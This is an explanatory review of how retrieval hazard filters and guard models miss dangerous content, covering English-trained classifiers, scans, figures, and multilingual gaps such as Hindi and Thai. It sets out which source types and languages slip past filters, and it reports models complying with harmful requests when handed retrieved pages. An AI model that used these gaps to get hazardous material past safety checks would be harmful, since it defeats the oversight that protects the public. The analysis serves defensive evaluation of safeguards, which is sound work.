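# Coverage gaps of retrieval hazard filters across languages, file formats and modalities

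## How a hazard filter reads what a model retrieves

A retrieval hazard filter decides whether a web page, file or passage found in a search may enter a language model's context. The context is everything the model takes as input while it produces an answer, including the user's question, the earlier conversation and search results. Developers fear that a capable model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack computer systems, so some of them screen search results to keep detailed technical material on these subjects from reaching the model. Most of these filters were trained on English prose. Searches also return scanned reports, diagrams, spreadsheets, recorded lectures and pages in many other languages, and a filter may work much less well on these, or not at all.

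A hazard filter usually uses a hazard classifier, a model trained to score each piece of content for dangerous technical detail. A developer could also use a guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard, a general safety classifier built mainly to judge users' requests and models' replies. Before either model can assess a downloaded file, a step called extraction converts the file into text, or into images if the model accepts them.

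This kind of screening is used alongside other safeguards. GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, covers five practices: filtering training data, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. The case for checking retrieved material rests on a weakness in data filtering.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the context

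A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If developers delete the documents on a dangerous subject before training, the weights won't contain that information and no prompt can extract it. Most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering of this kind, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates it effective against some unwanted capabilities, but expensive on large datasets and prone to error.

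A model's answer depends on both its weights and its context. Finding a fact in a passage and restating it is a general reading skill that a model learns from text on every subject. Deleting virology papers from the training data removes the facts in them but not this skill, so the model can still restate those facts when they appear in its context.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied how strictly they filtered the data.

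Their pipeline began with a blocklist. To build it, the team used Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, to extract specialised terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive biology. A second pass and a check to exclude terms equally common in ordinary biology left 6,178. Documents with two or more of these terms went on to a text classifier. The rest, 91.58% of roughly 410 million documents in the main training phase, stayed in the training data without further review. For the classifier, the team further trained ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time, on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored long documents in chunks, and a single high-scoring chunk was enough to remove the whole document. In the strictest setting, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught.

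The filtering removed knowledge of sensitive biology, as intended, without reducing reading ability. In a test of that knowledge that never shows the model the four possible answers side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the most strictly filtered one scored 24.4%, about what guessing would give. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and rewards following the passage as a whole, the same two models scored 47.1% and 47.3%.

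O'Brien and colleagues then wrote a second test to see how the filtered model performs when it is given the missing facts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn 1,000 abstracts from the sensitive papers into multiple-choice questions meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. In the closed-book form, the model saw only the question; in the open-book form, it also saw the abstract. EleutherAI's blog post on the project, *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the filtered model scored near chance on the closed-book questions and close to the unfiltered model on the open-book ones. EleutherAI suspects that the small remaining gap arose because the unfiltered model could use both its weights and the abstract.

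This setup made retrieval easy. No search took place, the right passage was always there, and nothing misleading came with it. The models were also small and had no training as assistants. A real search is noisier, but current models are far better at reading, so the result probably understates what a good model can do with a good document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, also concludes that online retrieval may give a model capabilities that its training left out.

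One defence, circuit breaking, did hold in the open-book test. It is a further round of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and models that had undergone it resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt. It failed once the team fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on sensitive papers. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A retrieval hazard filter doesn't help there either, because the person who runs the model also chooses its documents. The filter is useful in hosted systems, where the developer controls the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the open-book result for these systems, because a provider could keep sensitive material out of the weights and let only trusted users' models retrieve it.

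### WMDP, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

The sensitive papers and most of the test questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A public test of truly dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge close to the hazard: a precursor to it, a neighbouring topic, or one component of it. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions. Li, Pan and colleagues had experts remove sensitive and export-controlled material.

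Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on such a test probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions, however, that a reduced score does not demonstrate that the hazardous capability is gone. Some questions can also be guessed. O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, and that three language models could all answer 405 of its questions without seeing the question, so the team reported results on harder subsets. High scores are now common, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives four open models between 78% and 86% on the 1,273 biology questions.

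Both the filter and its test draw on WMDP. The blocklist's terms came from 15,231 papers that the WMDP team had marked as sensitive, and the classifier was trained to distinguish those same papers from general biology papers and other text. O'Brien and colleagues report how much proxy material their blocklist catches, but it is unknown whether it would do as well on actual hazardous material. Researchers who test with synthetic documents face a similar problem.

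### From download to context

O'Brien and colleagues built their pipeline to clean training data, but the same two stages could also filter what a search tool returns before a model reads it. Each source would then go through more steps than it might seem.

The search tool first returns a list of addresses with short snippets. These snippets are also retrieved text, and they may reach the model before the filter has screened the pages they come from. A program then downloads one of the files. If it is a web page, the extraction step removes menus and layout and keeps the running text. If it is a PDF, extraction usually copies the text layer, the machine-readable text stored in the file. A plain scan has no text layer, so the system needs optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image into text. The filter splits the extracted text into pieces short enough for the classifier, the classifier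 scores each piece, and the filter compares the scores with a threshold. If the source passes, the system adds it to the model's context.

The system may give the model content that the classifier did not score. For example, a PDF may have harmless main text but contain the technical detail in a diagram. The filter extracts the text layer, scores it and lets the file through. If the model is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, the system may then give it images of the pages, including the diagram. The same can happen with a long document, if the filter scores only the opening pages and the model gets all of them, or with a link to an attachment that the model later opens with another tool.

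The mismatch is dangerous only when the model can read something the filter can't. If both receive only the text layer, the diagram does no harm because neither can read it. A gap in the filter therefore has to be measured against what the particular model can read. A developer can create a gap without changing the filter by replacing a text-only model with one that reads images, or a model that reads mostly English with one that reads forty languages.

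### Three ways to miss

Sometimes the filter never receives the hazardous content because the extraction step skipped the figures, stopped at a page limit, or extracted the article without its supplementary spreadsheet. The fix is to send the filter everything the model will receive, since a better classifier would not help.

In other cases the filter cannot read the content. OCR may turn a poor scan into a string of broken words, and a text classifier cannot process an image file. Some language gaps are also of this kind. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues consists of terms taken from English-language work, so a page in another language might match few of them and never reach the classifier. Designers can easily overlook how a filter treats unreadable input. An empty or garbled extraction will often get a low score, so a filter that allows low-scoring files will let these through. Blocking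 every unreadable file prevents this but also excludes many harmless scans.

Finally, a filter can misjudge content that it reads correctly. O'Brien and colleagues saw this risk in their own classifier because its expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, while relevant knowledge might also appear in lectures, news articles or exams. They had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the rewrites to the training set. Unfamiliar text can also cause false positives. Their classifier was trained only on English text, and they suspect that the many translation exercises in one of their datasets led it to remove harmless items.

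The distinction matters for measurement because the usual test of a classifier counts only misjudgements. Testers hand it clean text and record how much it flags. For the filter as a whole, the share of hazardous items that it catches is a product:

share caught = share received × share of those readable × share of those flagged

In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 90% of the hazardous text it can read, but the system delivers readable text for only half of the hazardous files. If unreadable files pass, the filter catches 45% of the hazardous files, although the published figure would be 90%.

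### Recall, false positives and the threshold

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous items that it flags. Its miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is one minus the recall. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous. All of these depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks an item. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false-positive rate but never reduce them.

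The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had very different false-positive rates on different kinds of harmless text. On a test set of labelled papers and rewritten versions of them, its recall was 98% and its precision 58%. Together with the accuracy that O'Brien and colleagues report, those figures imply that it flagged about 54% of the harmless documents, which were largely general biology and so contained a lot of similar vocabulary. On ordinary English web text it flagged only 8.42% of all documents, so its false-positive rate there was at most roughly 9%. Recall can vary just as much between kinds of source.

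The team set the classifier's threshold very low, at 0.0105, because they preferred removing too much to missing something. In the final training phase, this threshold removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. The documents removed at the low threshold included a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

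Such errors do little harm in training, where other text can replace what is lost, but in retrieval each one blocks a page that some user wanted. The effect of missing a hazardous document differs even more between the two settings. A few such documents among hundreds of millions may have little effect on a model's weights, but a single one in the context window can be enough to give the model hazardous knowledge, as the open-book test showed with one abstract per question. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' recall on the actual training data because labelling so much text was impractical. They inferred from the fall in WMDP scores that recall was high enough.

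### Why an average recall misleads

Suppose hazardous items come from four kinds of source, and the filter does well on some and badly on others. Its overall recall is the average of its recall on each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the hazardous items. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Kind of source | Share of hazardous items | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
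| English web pages | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.630 | 0.070 |
| Pages in other languages | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Scans | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Figures | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| All sources | 1.00 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.245 |

A test on English pages alone would show a recall of 0.90, but recall across all hazardous items is 0.755. Scans and figures make up 15% of the hazardous items and 53% of the misses. Raising recall on scans from 0.20 to 0.70 would add 0.05 to overall recall, compared with 0.035 from raising English recall to 0.95.

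The average also assumes a fixed mix of sources. Someone who can choose the type of source can use only the type in the bottom row of the table, where the filter's recall is zero. If users can make that choice, the lowest recall in the table is the right measure of the filter's protection.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A model that finds the English page blocked may go on to the next search result, and the results that get through are disproportionately those that the filter reads badly. Copies increase the chance that the information gets through. If a search returns the same information as an English page and as a scan, and the filter blocks the page with probability 0.90 and the scan with probability 0.20, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.90 × 0.20, or 0.82, assuming the two outcomes are independent.

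### The objection that people can search anyway

O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that if a model can find a harmful document with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model's help is likely to be limited. The conference version, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), keeps the open-book result but omits the footnote.

The doubt is fair, and it applies to the paper's own test. The questions were written so that a non-expert with the abstract could answer them easily. Someone who had the abstract would not have needed a model, so the test shows that retrieval restores a model's answers, but not that anyone benefits from this. A retrieval hazard filter adds very little protection when the answer is in one plain English sentence on a public page.

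The argument is weaker when a document is easy to find but hard to use. A novice may not understand a specialist paper or notice which details matter. The useful information may also be spread over thirty conflicting papers, which a model can read in minutes and reconcile. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) gives some idea of the size of the effect. The study compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline.

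That is strong evidence against treating a search engine and a language model as interchangeable, but weaker evidence about retrieval. The models in the study could draw on knowledge in their weights, so the ratio combines the effect of that knowledge with the effect of helping people to read. Participants also did the tasks on a computer, not at a laboratory bench, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises reading the 4.16 figure with the limits of such benchmarks in mind. A cleaner experiment would compare novices given a search tool and a model with filtered training data to novices given only the search tool.

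Until someone runs it, the objection has to be judged source by source. It is strongest for clear English web pages, which most filters also handle best. The model's reading helps the user most with a paper in a language they don't know, a bad scan, or a diagram that only a specialist could interpret, and an English text filter is least likely to have read these at all.

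## An English filter tested on English web pages

English web pages should be the easiest material for a retrieval hazard filter, so its performance on them is a baseline for its performance on scans, figures and other languages. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports that Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3, given only the text of each page, flagged just 39.4% of the pages that supplied what a harmful request asked for.

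The figure comes from a side experiment. The team, at the National University of Singapore, mainly wanted to know why language models with a web tool comply with harmful requests more often than models without one. To study this, they built HarmURLBench, a dataset of real web pages on harmful subjects, graded by how much help each page gives.

### How the team found and graded the pages

The study started with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing whether models refuse. For each request, a language model wrote a short search query, and a program sent it to Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex and downloaded up to 15 results. GPT-4 then scored every page from 1 to 5 on topical relevance, which is how closely the page matches the subject of the request, and on stance, which is how far the page fulfils the request. A stance score of 5 means the page delivers everything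 the request asks for, and a score of 1 means it opposes the request, for instance with safety warnings or counterarguments. The query-writing model used both scores to improve its next query, for up to ten rounds.

The queries were meant to find helpful pages, but the searches also returned warnings, news and reference articles, which filled the lower stance levels. The team kept only pages with a relevance of at least 3, and at most one page per stance level for each request. This limit allowed up to 1,600 pages, and the team found 1,405, including 281 opposing pages (stance 1) and 296 enabling pages (stance 5).

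To check the labels, two graduate students scored 300 of the pages again without seeing GPT-4's scores. Nawal and colleagues report agreement as a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The main annotator's agreement with GPT-4 was 0.72 for stance and 0.81 for relevance. The students agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.77 and 0.83. Most disagreements were one level apart, and they typically concerned pages with a defensive purpose that still contained operational detail. A hazard filter has to judge such pages, but the team removed the clearly ambiguous ones, which probably made the filter's task easier. The dataset card for *HarmURLBench* also reports that 74 mislabelled entries were removed after GPT-4o rechecked the data.

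As with WMDP, releasing everything would have been risky, so the team published the scoring rubric but requires manual approval for access to the web addresses, labels and saved page text. Researchers must identify themselves, use the data only for safety research and not share it. Those with access can repeat the test on identical text, even if the original pages have changed.

### What Llama Guard flagged

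In the page-only test, Llama-Guard-3-8B scored each page once without seeing any request. The team ran this test on all 1,498 pages they had collected, including some they later dropped from the dataset.

| Stance of the page | Pages | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opposing) | 320 | 60 | 18.8% |
| 2 | 300 | 63 | 21.0% |
| 3 (neutral) | 274 | 56 | 20.4% |
| 4 | 289 | 79 | 27.3% |
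| 5 (enabling) | 315 | 124 | 39.4% |
| All | 1,498 | 382 | 25.5% |

If the enabling pages count as hazardous and the opposing ones as harmless, the filter misses 60.6% of hazardous pages (a recall of 39.4%) and flags 18.8% of harmless ones, so it separates the two groups only weakly. The share of pages flagged hardly changes between stance 1 and stance 3. At stance 4, where a page supplies most of what the request asks for, 73% of pages pass the filter.

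For each of the 577 opposing and enabling pages in the final dataset, the team then scored the request alone, the page alone, and both together. For the combined check, they presented the request as the user's message and the page as the model's reply. They repeated this check on the same pages with a neutral instruction to summarise the page in place of the harmful request. As a control, they used 488 questions from the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA, each with an ordinary web page.

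| Request | Pages | Request alone | Page alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 281 opposing | 96.8% | 37.0% | 83.3% |
| Harmful | 296 enabling | 97.3% | 53.7% | 88.9% |
| Harmful | All 577 | 97.1% | 45.6% | 86.1% |
| Summarise | All 577 | 0% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| Quiz question | 488 ordinary | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

The combined check flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 benign ones. Checking the request alone flagged 97.1%, so adding the page lowered detection by 11 points. With the neutral instruction, the check flagged only 35.0% of the same pages. That is fewer than Llama Guard flagged when given the page without a request, so the harmless instruction evidently made some pages look safer.

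A further breakdown gives a similar result. When Llama Guard had flagged the request by itself, it flagged 78.2% of the pairs even if it had rated the page safe. There were only 17 pairs whose request it had not flagged, and it let nearly all of them through. Nawal and colleagues conclude that the combined check is close to a request classifier with some extra context. They still think it is worth deploying, but it gives little protection to a system that reads hazardous pages while doing an innocent-looking task.

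Llama Guard's results on the page alone differed between the two experiments. It flagged 18.8% of opposing pages and 39.4% of enabling pages in the page-only test, but 37.0% and 53.7% in the later experiment. The choice of pages can't explain this. The later experiment's 281 opposing pages are a subset of the earlier 320, yet Llama Guard flagged about 104 of them, compared with only 60 of all 320 in the page-only test. The pages probably reached the classifier in a different form, such as with another prompt or length limit, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Page-only recall seems to lie somewhere between 39% and 54%, depending on set-up details that a developer might not think important.

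### Judging a request and judging a document

Llama Guard's design helps explain these results. Under its prompt template, which *AgentDoG* (2026) reproduces, the model assesses the safety of only the last message from one participant in a conversation. The template has no place for a document. Llama Guard 4, a newer model that also accepts images, has the same two uses as Llama Guard 3, according to *Prefix Probing* (2025). A developer who screens web pages with either model has to present each page as a user's or an assistant's message.

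A guard model learns to recognise harmful aims in requests, which usually reveal what the person wants, but a document may reveal no aim. A safety manual, a thesis and a criminal's guide can contain the same procedure, and a hazard filter should treat it the same way in all three. A classifier that relies on signs of bad intent will tend to pass a dry technical page and flag a warning full of alarming words.

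Developers also test guard models mostly on conversations. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces another guard model and evaluates it on prompts and responses, with HarmBench among its five prompt benchmarks. The 97.1% for requests therefore came from familiar material. A verdict on a request also reveals little about the text that accompanies it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models and found that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe.

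The opposite case, a harmless request with harmful text, matters more for retrieval. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine language models ordinary tasks such as translating or summarising, together with 1,357 harmful passages of about 311 tokens each. On the translation task, the models produced harmful output for 51.2% of the passages on average. Separate safety classifiers could catch some of this, but the detection rates of the four they tested fell by at least 0.25 when the harmful passage was part of a longer harmless text.

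Many web pages mix relevant text with unrelated text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a document classifier marked 18% of training documents as medical, but a finer method found that only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A single score for a whole page therefore reflects both the relevant and the unrelated text. Scoring a page in pieces, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their training data, reduces this problem.

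*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding one retrieved document to a guard model's input significantly changed its verdicts on requests and replies, while adding more documents changed few further verdicts.

Llama Guard did better when Nawal and colleagues used it on the models' replies. In the runs with a fetched page, it reduced the share of harmful replies from 46.4% to 5.1%, though with a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%. Its input included the harmful request in this test too, which may again explain part of its success.

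### Which unflagged pages are misses

Pages that oppose a harmful request still made models less safe, although Llama Guard is usually right to pass them. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o rate replies from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight models, the mean rating rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.25 with an opposing one, and the increase was statistically reliable for five of the models.

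Most of the harmful detail seems to have come from the models' weights. In two Qwen models, 88% to 90% of the three-word sequences in the affected replies did not appear on the page. When the team rewrote the pages to remove words specific to the harmful subject but kept the warnings, the models became much more likely to refuse. The pages apparently prompted the models to reproduce detail they had learned in training. A hazard filter can't prevent this without blocking safety advice. The effect should be weaker in a model whose developers removed that information from the training data.

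It may also depend on the model. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open models harmful questions with different sets of English Wikipedia articles. Articles containing the answer raised the rate of harmful replies for all five models, but related articles without the answer clearly raised it only for the Qwen model. The models answered 41% to 91% of the questions correctly when given the article with the answer, and 4% to 19% when given only related articles. These figures suggest that a filter could do a lot of good even if it caught only the pages that contain the answer. The results also show that a list of trusted sites can't replace a filter, since all the articles came from Wikipedia.

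An enabling page that the filter doesn't flag counts as a miss, but it often contains no dangerous technical knowledge. Only 42 of the 320 requests concern chemical or biological harm, and another 52 concern cybercrime. The largest group, with 80 requests, asks for copyrighted text, so an enabling page may just contain song lyrics or a chapter of a novel. Llama Guard assigned the intellectual property category most often at every stance level, and indiscriminate weapons was among the top three categories only for the opposing pages. Nawal and colleagues don't break the page results down by subject, so recall on pages about weapons could be well above or below 39.4%.

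### Classifiers built for documents

Guard models differ too much for one to represent all filters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three of them judge the same replies. On questions about biological weapons, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of the replies, Google's ShieldGemma 17% and the Allen Institute's WildGuard 21%. All three are built for conversations, so a classifier trained on documents might do better on web pages.

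Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, built such a classifier at Microsoft to clean training data. They trained their model, HarmFormer, on 253,000 web pages to classify each page as safe, topical or toxic. A topical page discusses a harm without promoting it, so the model is trained directly to distinguish a warning from a guide. On the test pages, HarmFormer had 0.88 precision and 0.81 recall for toxic content.

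In the same study, HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, had a recall of 0.29 on these pages and 0.78 after further training on labelled pages. Part of that gain came from learning new kinds of harm, since HateBERT originally covered mainly hate speech.

HarmFormer's figures should be read with some caution because GPT-4 Omni labelled both the training and the test pages. Mendu and colleagues compared its labels with those of human experts on 491 pages and found that it had identified only 79% of the toxic ones. HarmFormer's recall ranged from 0.44 for hate and violence to 0.88 for sexual content and self-harm, and many of its false positives were pages that merely reported a harmful event. None of its five categories is specific to biological or chemical weapons, though one includes hacking.

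Tests closer to weapons knowledge are less complete. Anthropic has built classifiers to look for weapons information in training documents. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) applied a keyword filter to CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research, and removed 0.46%, 20.87% or 70.40% of the records, depending on how strict the filter was. These percentages show how much of the collection each setting removes, but not how many hazardous records it catches.

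LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested several open guard models on 33 tasks meant to be dangerous and 40 routine research tasks, with biological data files placed directly in the models' input. It found that the models were poor at flagging the dangerous tasks and also blocked legitimate research. This agrees with the results on HarmURLBench, but many of the files contained genetic sequences or tables, which are harder for a text classifier to assess than English web pages.

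Nawal and colleagues tested only English HTML pages. They expect that results could differ in other languages because safety training and web content vary by language. They also note that images, video and PDFs embedded in a page may pose their own risks.

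## The same harmful text in seventeen languages

To find out whether a filter works less well in other languages, testers need texts that differ only in language. Web pages gathered separately in English and Hindi would also differ in subject, length and style, any of which could change a filter's score. PolyGuardPrompts, a public test for guard models, avoids this problem by presenting the same conversations in 17 languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) released it with a training set and their own guard models in *PolyGuard*.

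### How the test works

The conversations come from WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. GPT-4o translated the test portion by writing a draft, listing possible errors and then revising the draft. The result covers English, ten other European languages, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Kumar and colleagues left out low-resource languages, which have little text for training models, because they lacked good enough models for those languages.

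Each translation kept the safety label of its English original, so if a translation loses the harmful detail, a guard that correctly passes it is still scored as having missed a harmful text. To check for this, the team sampled 50 texts in each language and had three speakers of that language rate each one. Translation quality averaged 81 out of 100, and the majority verdict on a translation nearly always matched the verdict on the original (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed much less with one another about what was harmful, at 0.46. Most of the uncertainty in the labels therefore comes from disagreement among annotators rather than from translation.

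*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compiles the scores of earlier guards on the replies and adds its own. The table shows some of these scores as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Guard model | Parameters | F1 on replies, 17 languages |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 50.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 53.4 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 63.5 |
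| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 65.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 74.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 78.1 |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly | 0.8 billion | 83.1 |

The replies are more relevant to a hazard filter than the prompts because a reply, like a document, contains the information itself. They are also harder to judge than the prompts, on which PolyGuard-Qwen scored 87.1.

Small differences in the table mean little, because a guard's score can change by several points when it is retested. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran some of the same guards on PolyGuardPrompts and got an F1 of 57 for PolyGuard-Qwen on the replies, 17 points below the original figure. For Qwen3Guard-Gen it got 71, compared with 78 originally. The cause of these differences is unclear.

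### Errors in Hindi and Thai

HaloGuard 2.0-Poly scores a reply token by token and flags it once three tokens in a row reach a fixed threshold. Lenin and colleagues trained it on 1,055,192 conversations from the PolyGuard training set, which covers all 17 languages in the test, so none was new to it. All three work at Astroware AI, which makes HaloGuard, and have an interest in good results, but they also published the errors by language group, including the poor results.

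| Language group | Miss rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 85.5 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 82.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 83.1 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 64.2 |

About 284 of the 1,709 labelled replies in each language are harmful, so these rates correspond to about 13 misses in English, 34 in Thai and 63 in Hindi. At this sample size, the Hindi rate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way and the English rate by less, so chance can't explain the gap between them. The average miss rate across the 17 languages is 7.5%, but Hindi and Thai alone account for 27% of all the misses.

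The guard misses more harmful replies in Hindi than in English and also flags more harmless ones, so it must be worse at telling the two apart in Hindi. If the only problem were a threshold too high for Hindi, it would flag fewer harmless replies. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, and harmless replies already make up about 45% of those it flags in Hindi, compared with about 20% in English.

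The true miss rates may be higher in every language. After a first round of training, the guard missed 31.7% of harmful replies on average. Lenin and colleagues then trained it on generated examples modelled on its failures on this same test, and the average fell to 7.5%. The training set shares no conversation with the test, but some of the improvement is probably specific to the test. Even after this extra training, the guard performed much worse in Hindi than in English.

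### How F1 can hide misses

Many papers on guard models report only F1 for each language. In terms of counts, it is:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false positives)

F1 weighs misses and false positives equally, so on its own it doesn't show which error a guard makes more often. In Hindi, HaloGuard has an F1 of 64 and a recall of 78%, meaning that it flags 78% of harmful items. BabelGuard-7B, which Zhao and colleagues built, has an F1 of 66 on the replies in their own test, with almost no false positives but a recall of only 49%. Two guards with nearly the same F1 can therefore miss very different shares of harmful items, in this case 22% and 51%, although the tests differ and these figures don't show which guard is better. For a retrieval hazard filter, that difference matters much more than the two points of F1, because one missed document can be enough to cause harm.

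F1 also depends on the share of test items that are harmful. In PolyGuardPrompts, 16.6% of the replies are harmful. If harmful and harmless replies were equally common and HaloGuard's error rates in Hindi stayed the same, its F1 would be about 82. Comparing an English score from one benchmark with a multilingual score from another therefore can't establish a language gap, even for the same guard.

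Reporting only false positives can be even more misleading. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems on hate speech in 11 languages. They point out that a system may flag little in the language it handles worst because it recognises little there, so that language can look the most fairly treated on this measure. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages grew. HaloGuard handled Arabic almost as well as the European languages, so the weak languages evidently vary with the system and the subject.

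### Comparisons with other guards and tests

Kumar and colleagues don't report errors for each language, but they ran several guards on the English and non-English versions of the same benchmarks. The benchmarks include MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts translated into nine other languages, and RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text in 28 languages.

| Guard model | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other languages |
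|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 85.3 | 38.6 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 91.8 | 50.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 93.9 | 86.4 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 48.5 | 44.9 |

All four guards have lower F1 scores outside English, but the size of the drop varies widely. MD-Judge and DuoGuard score very well in English but lose about half of their score or more in other languages. PolyGuard-Qwen, which was trained in 17 languages, loses about eight points. Llama Guard 3 loses the least, but on RTP-LX it is nearly as weak in English as in other languages, so a small gap between languages doesn't mean that a guard is good.

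Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, BabelSafe, covers 13 language settings. A language model wrote its test items directly in each language, following safety rules taken from local AI regulations. BabelGuard-7B's F1 barely varies across these settings. On requests in professional language, it ranges from 0.88 in European French to 0.93 in Portuguese, with English at 0.92. These results need not contradict the pattern, because BabelSafe includes neither Hindi nor Thai. Turkish is its only language outside the PolyGuardPrompts set, and in the others HaloGuard's F1 is also within five points of its English score. Both sets of results indicate that a guard can work about equally well in the most widely supported languages.

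IndicGuard is the better test of whether Hindi is hard in itself. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, trained a guard on English and ten South Asian languages, with 25,007 examples in each. On prompts, its F1 was 0.891 in English and 0.887 in Hindi, and the average gap between English and the ten other languages was 0.012. This F1 is an average over harmful and harmless items, which tends to make gaps look smaller. But if HaloGuard's error rates are converted to the same kind of average, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, its Hindi score is still about 13 points below its English score.

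More Hindi training data can't explain IndicGuard's better result. If HaloGuard's training set were split evenly across languages, it would contain about 62,000 Hindi conversations, more than twice as many as IndicGuard had. The underlying models may matter more. IndicGuard builds on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, five times as many as HaloGuard has, and Bramhecha and colleagues chose it partly because it handles many languages. IndicGuard's test may also have been easier, because Google Translate produced much of both the training and the test text, and the guard could have learned that style.

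Bramhecha and colleagues report no miss rates by language. Their one attempt to separate misses from false positives used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, 250 of which are harmless but sound risky. They report that the guard flagged 58.57% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. However, these percentages fit a test in which 449 prompts counted as harmful and only one as harmless, which suggests a labelling mistake, so neither figure is much use for measuring recall or false positives.

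### Why a guard gets worse in another language

The simplest explanation is that nobody trained the guard to separate harmful from harmless text in that language. A multilingual language model represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways, so what a guard learns in English partly carries over. Where the representations differ, the guard classifies some harmful texts as harmless. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of this kind on MultiJail. The Aegis 2.0 guard, trained on 30,000 English examples, had an F1 of 53 on a group of languages that included English and 19 on a group that didn't. WildGuard, also trained in English, scored 75 and 51. The paper's own guard, trained on 30,000 English and 6,000 other examples, scored 97 and 96, although none of its training examples were in the second group of languages.

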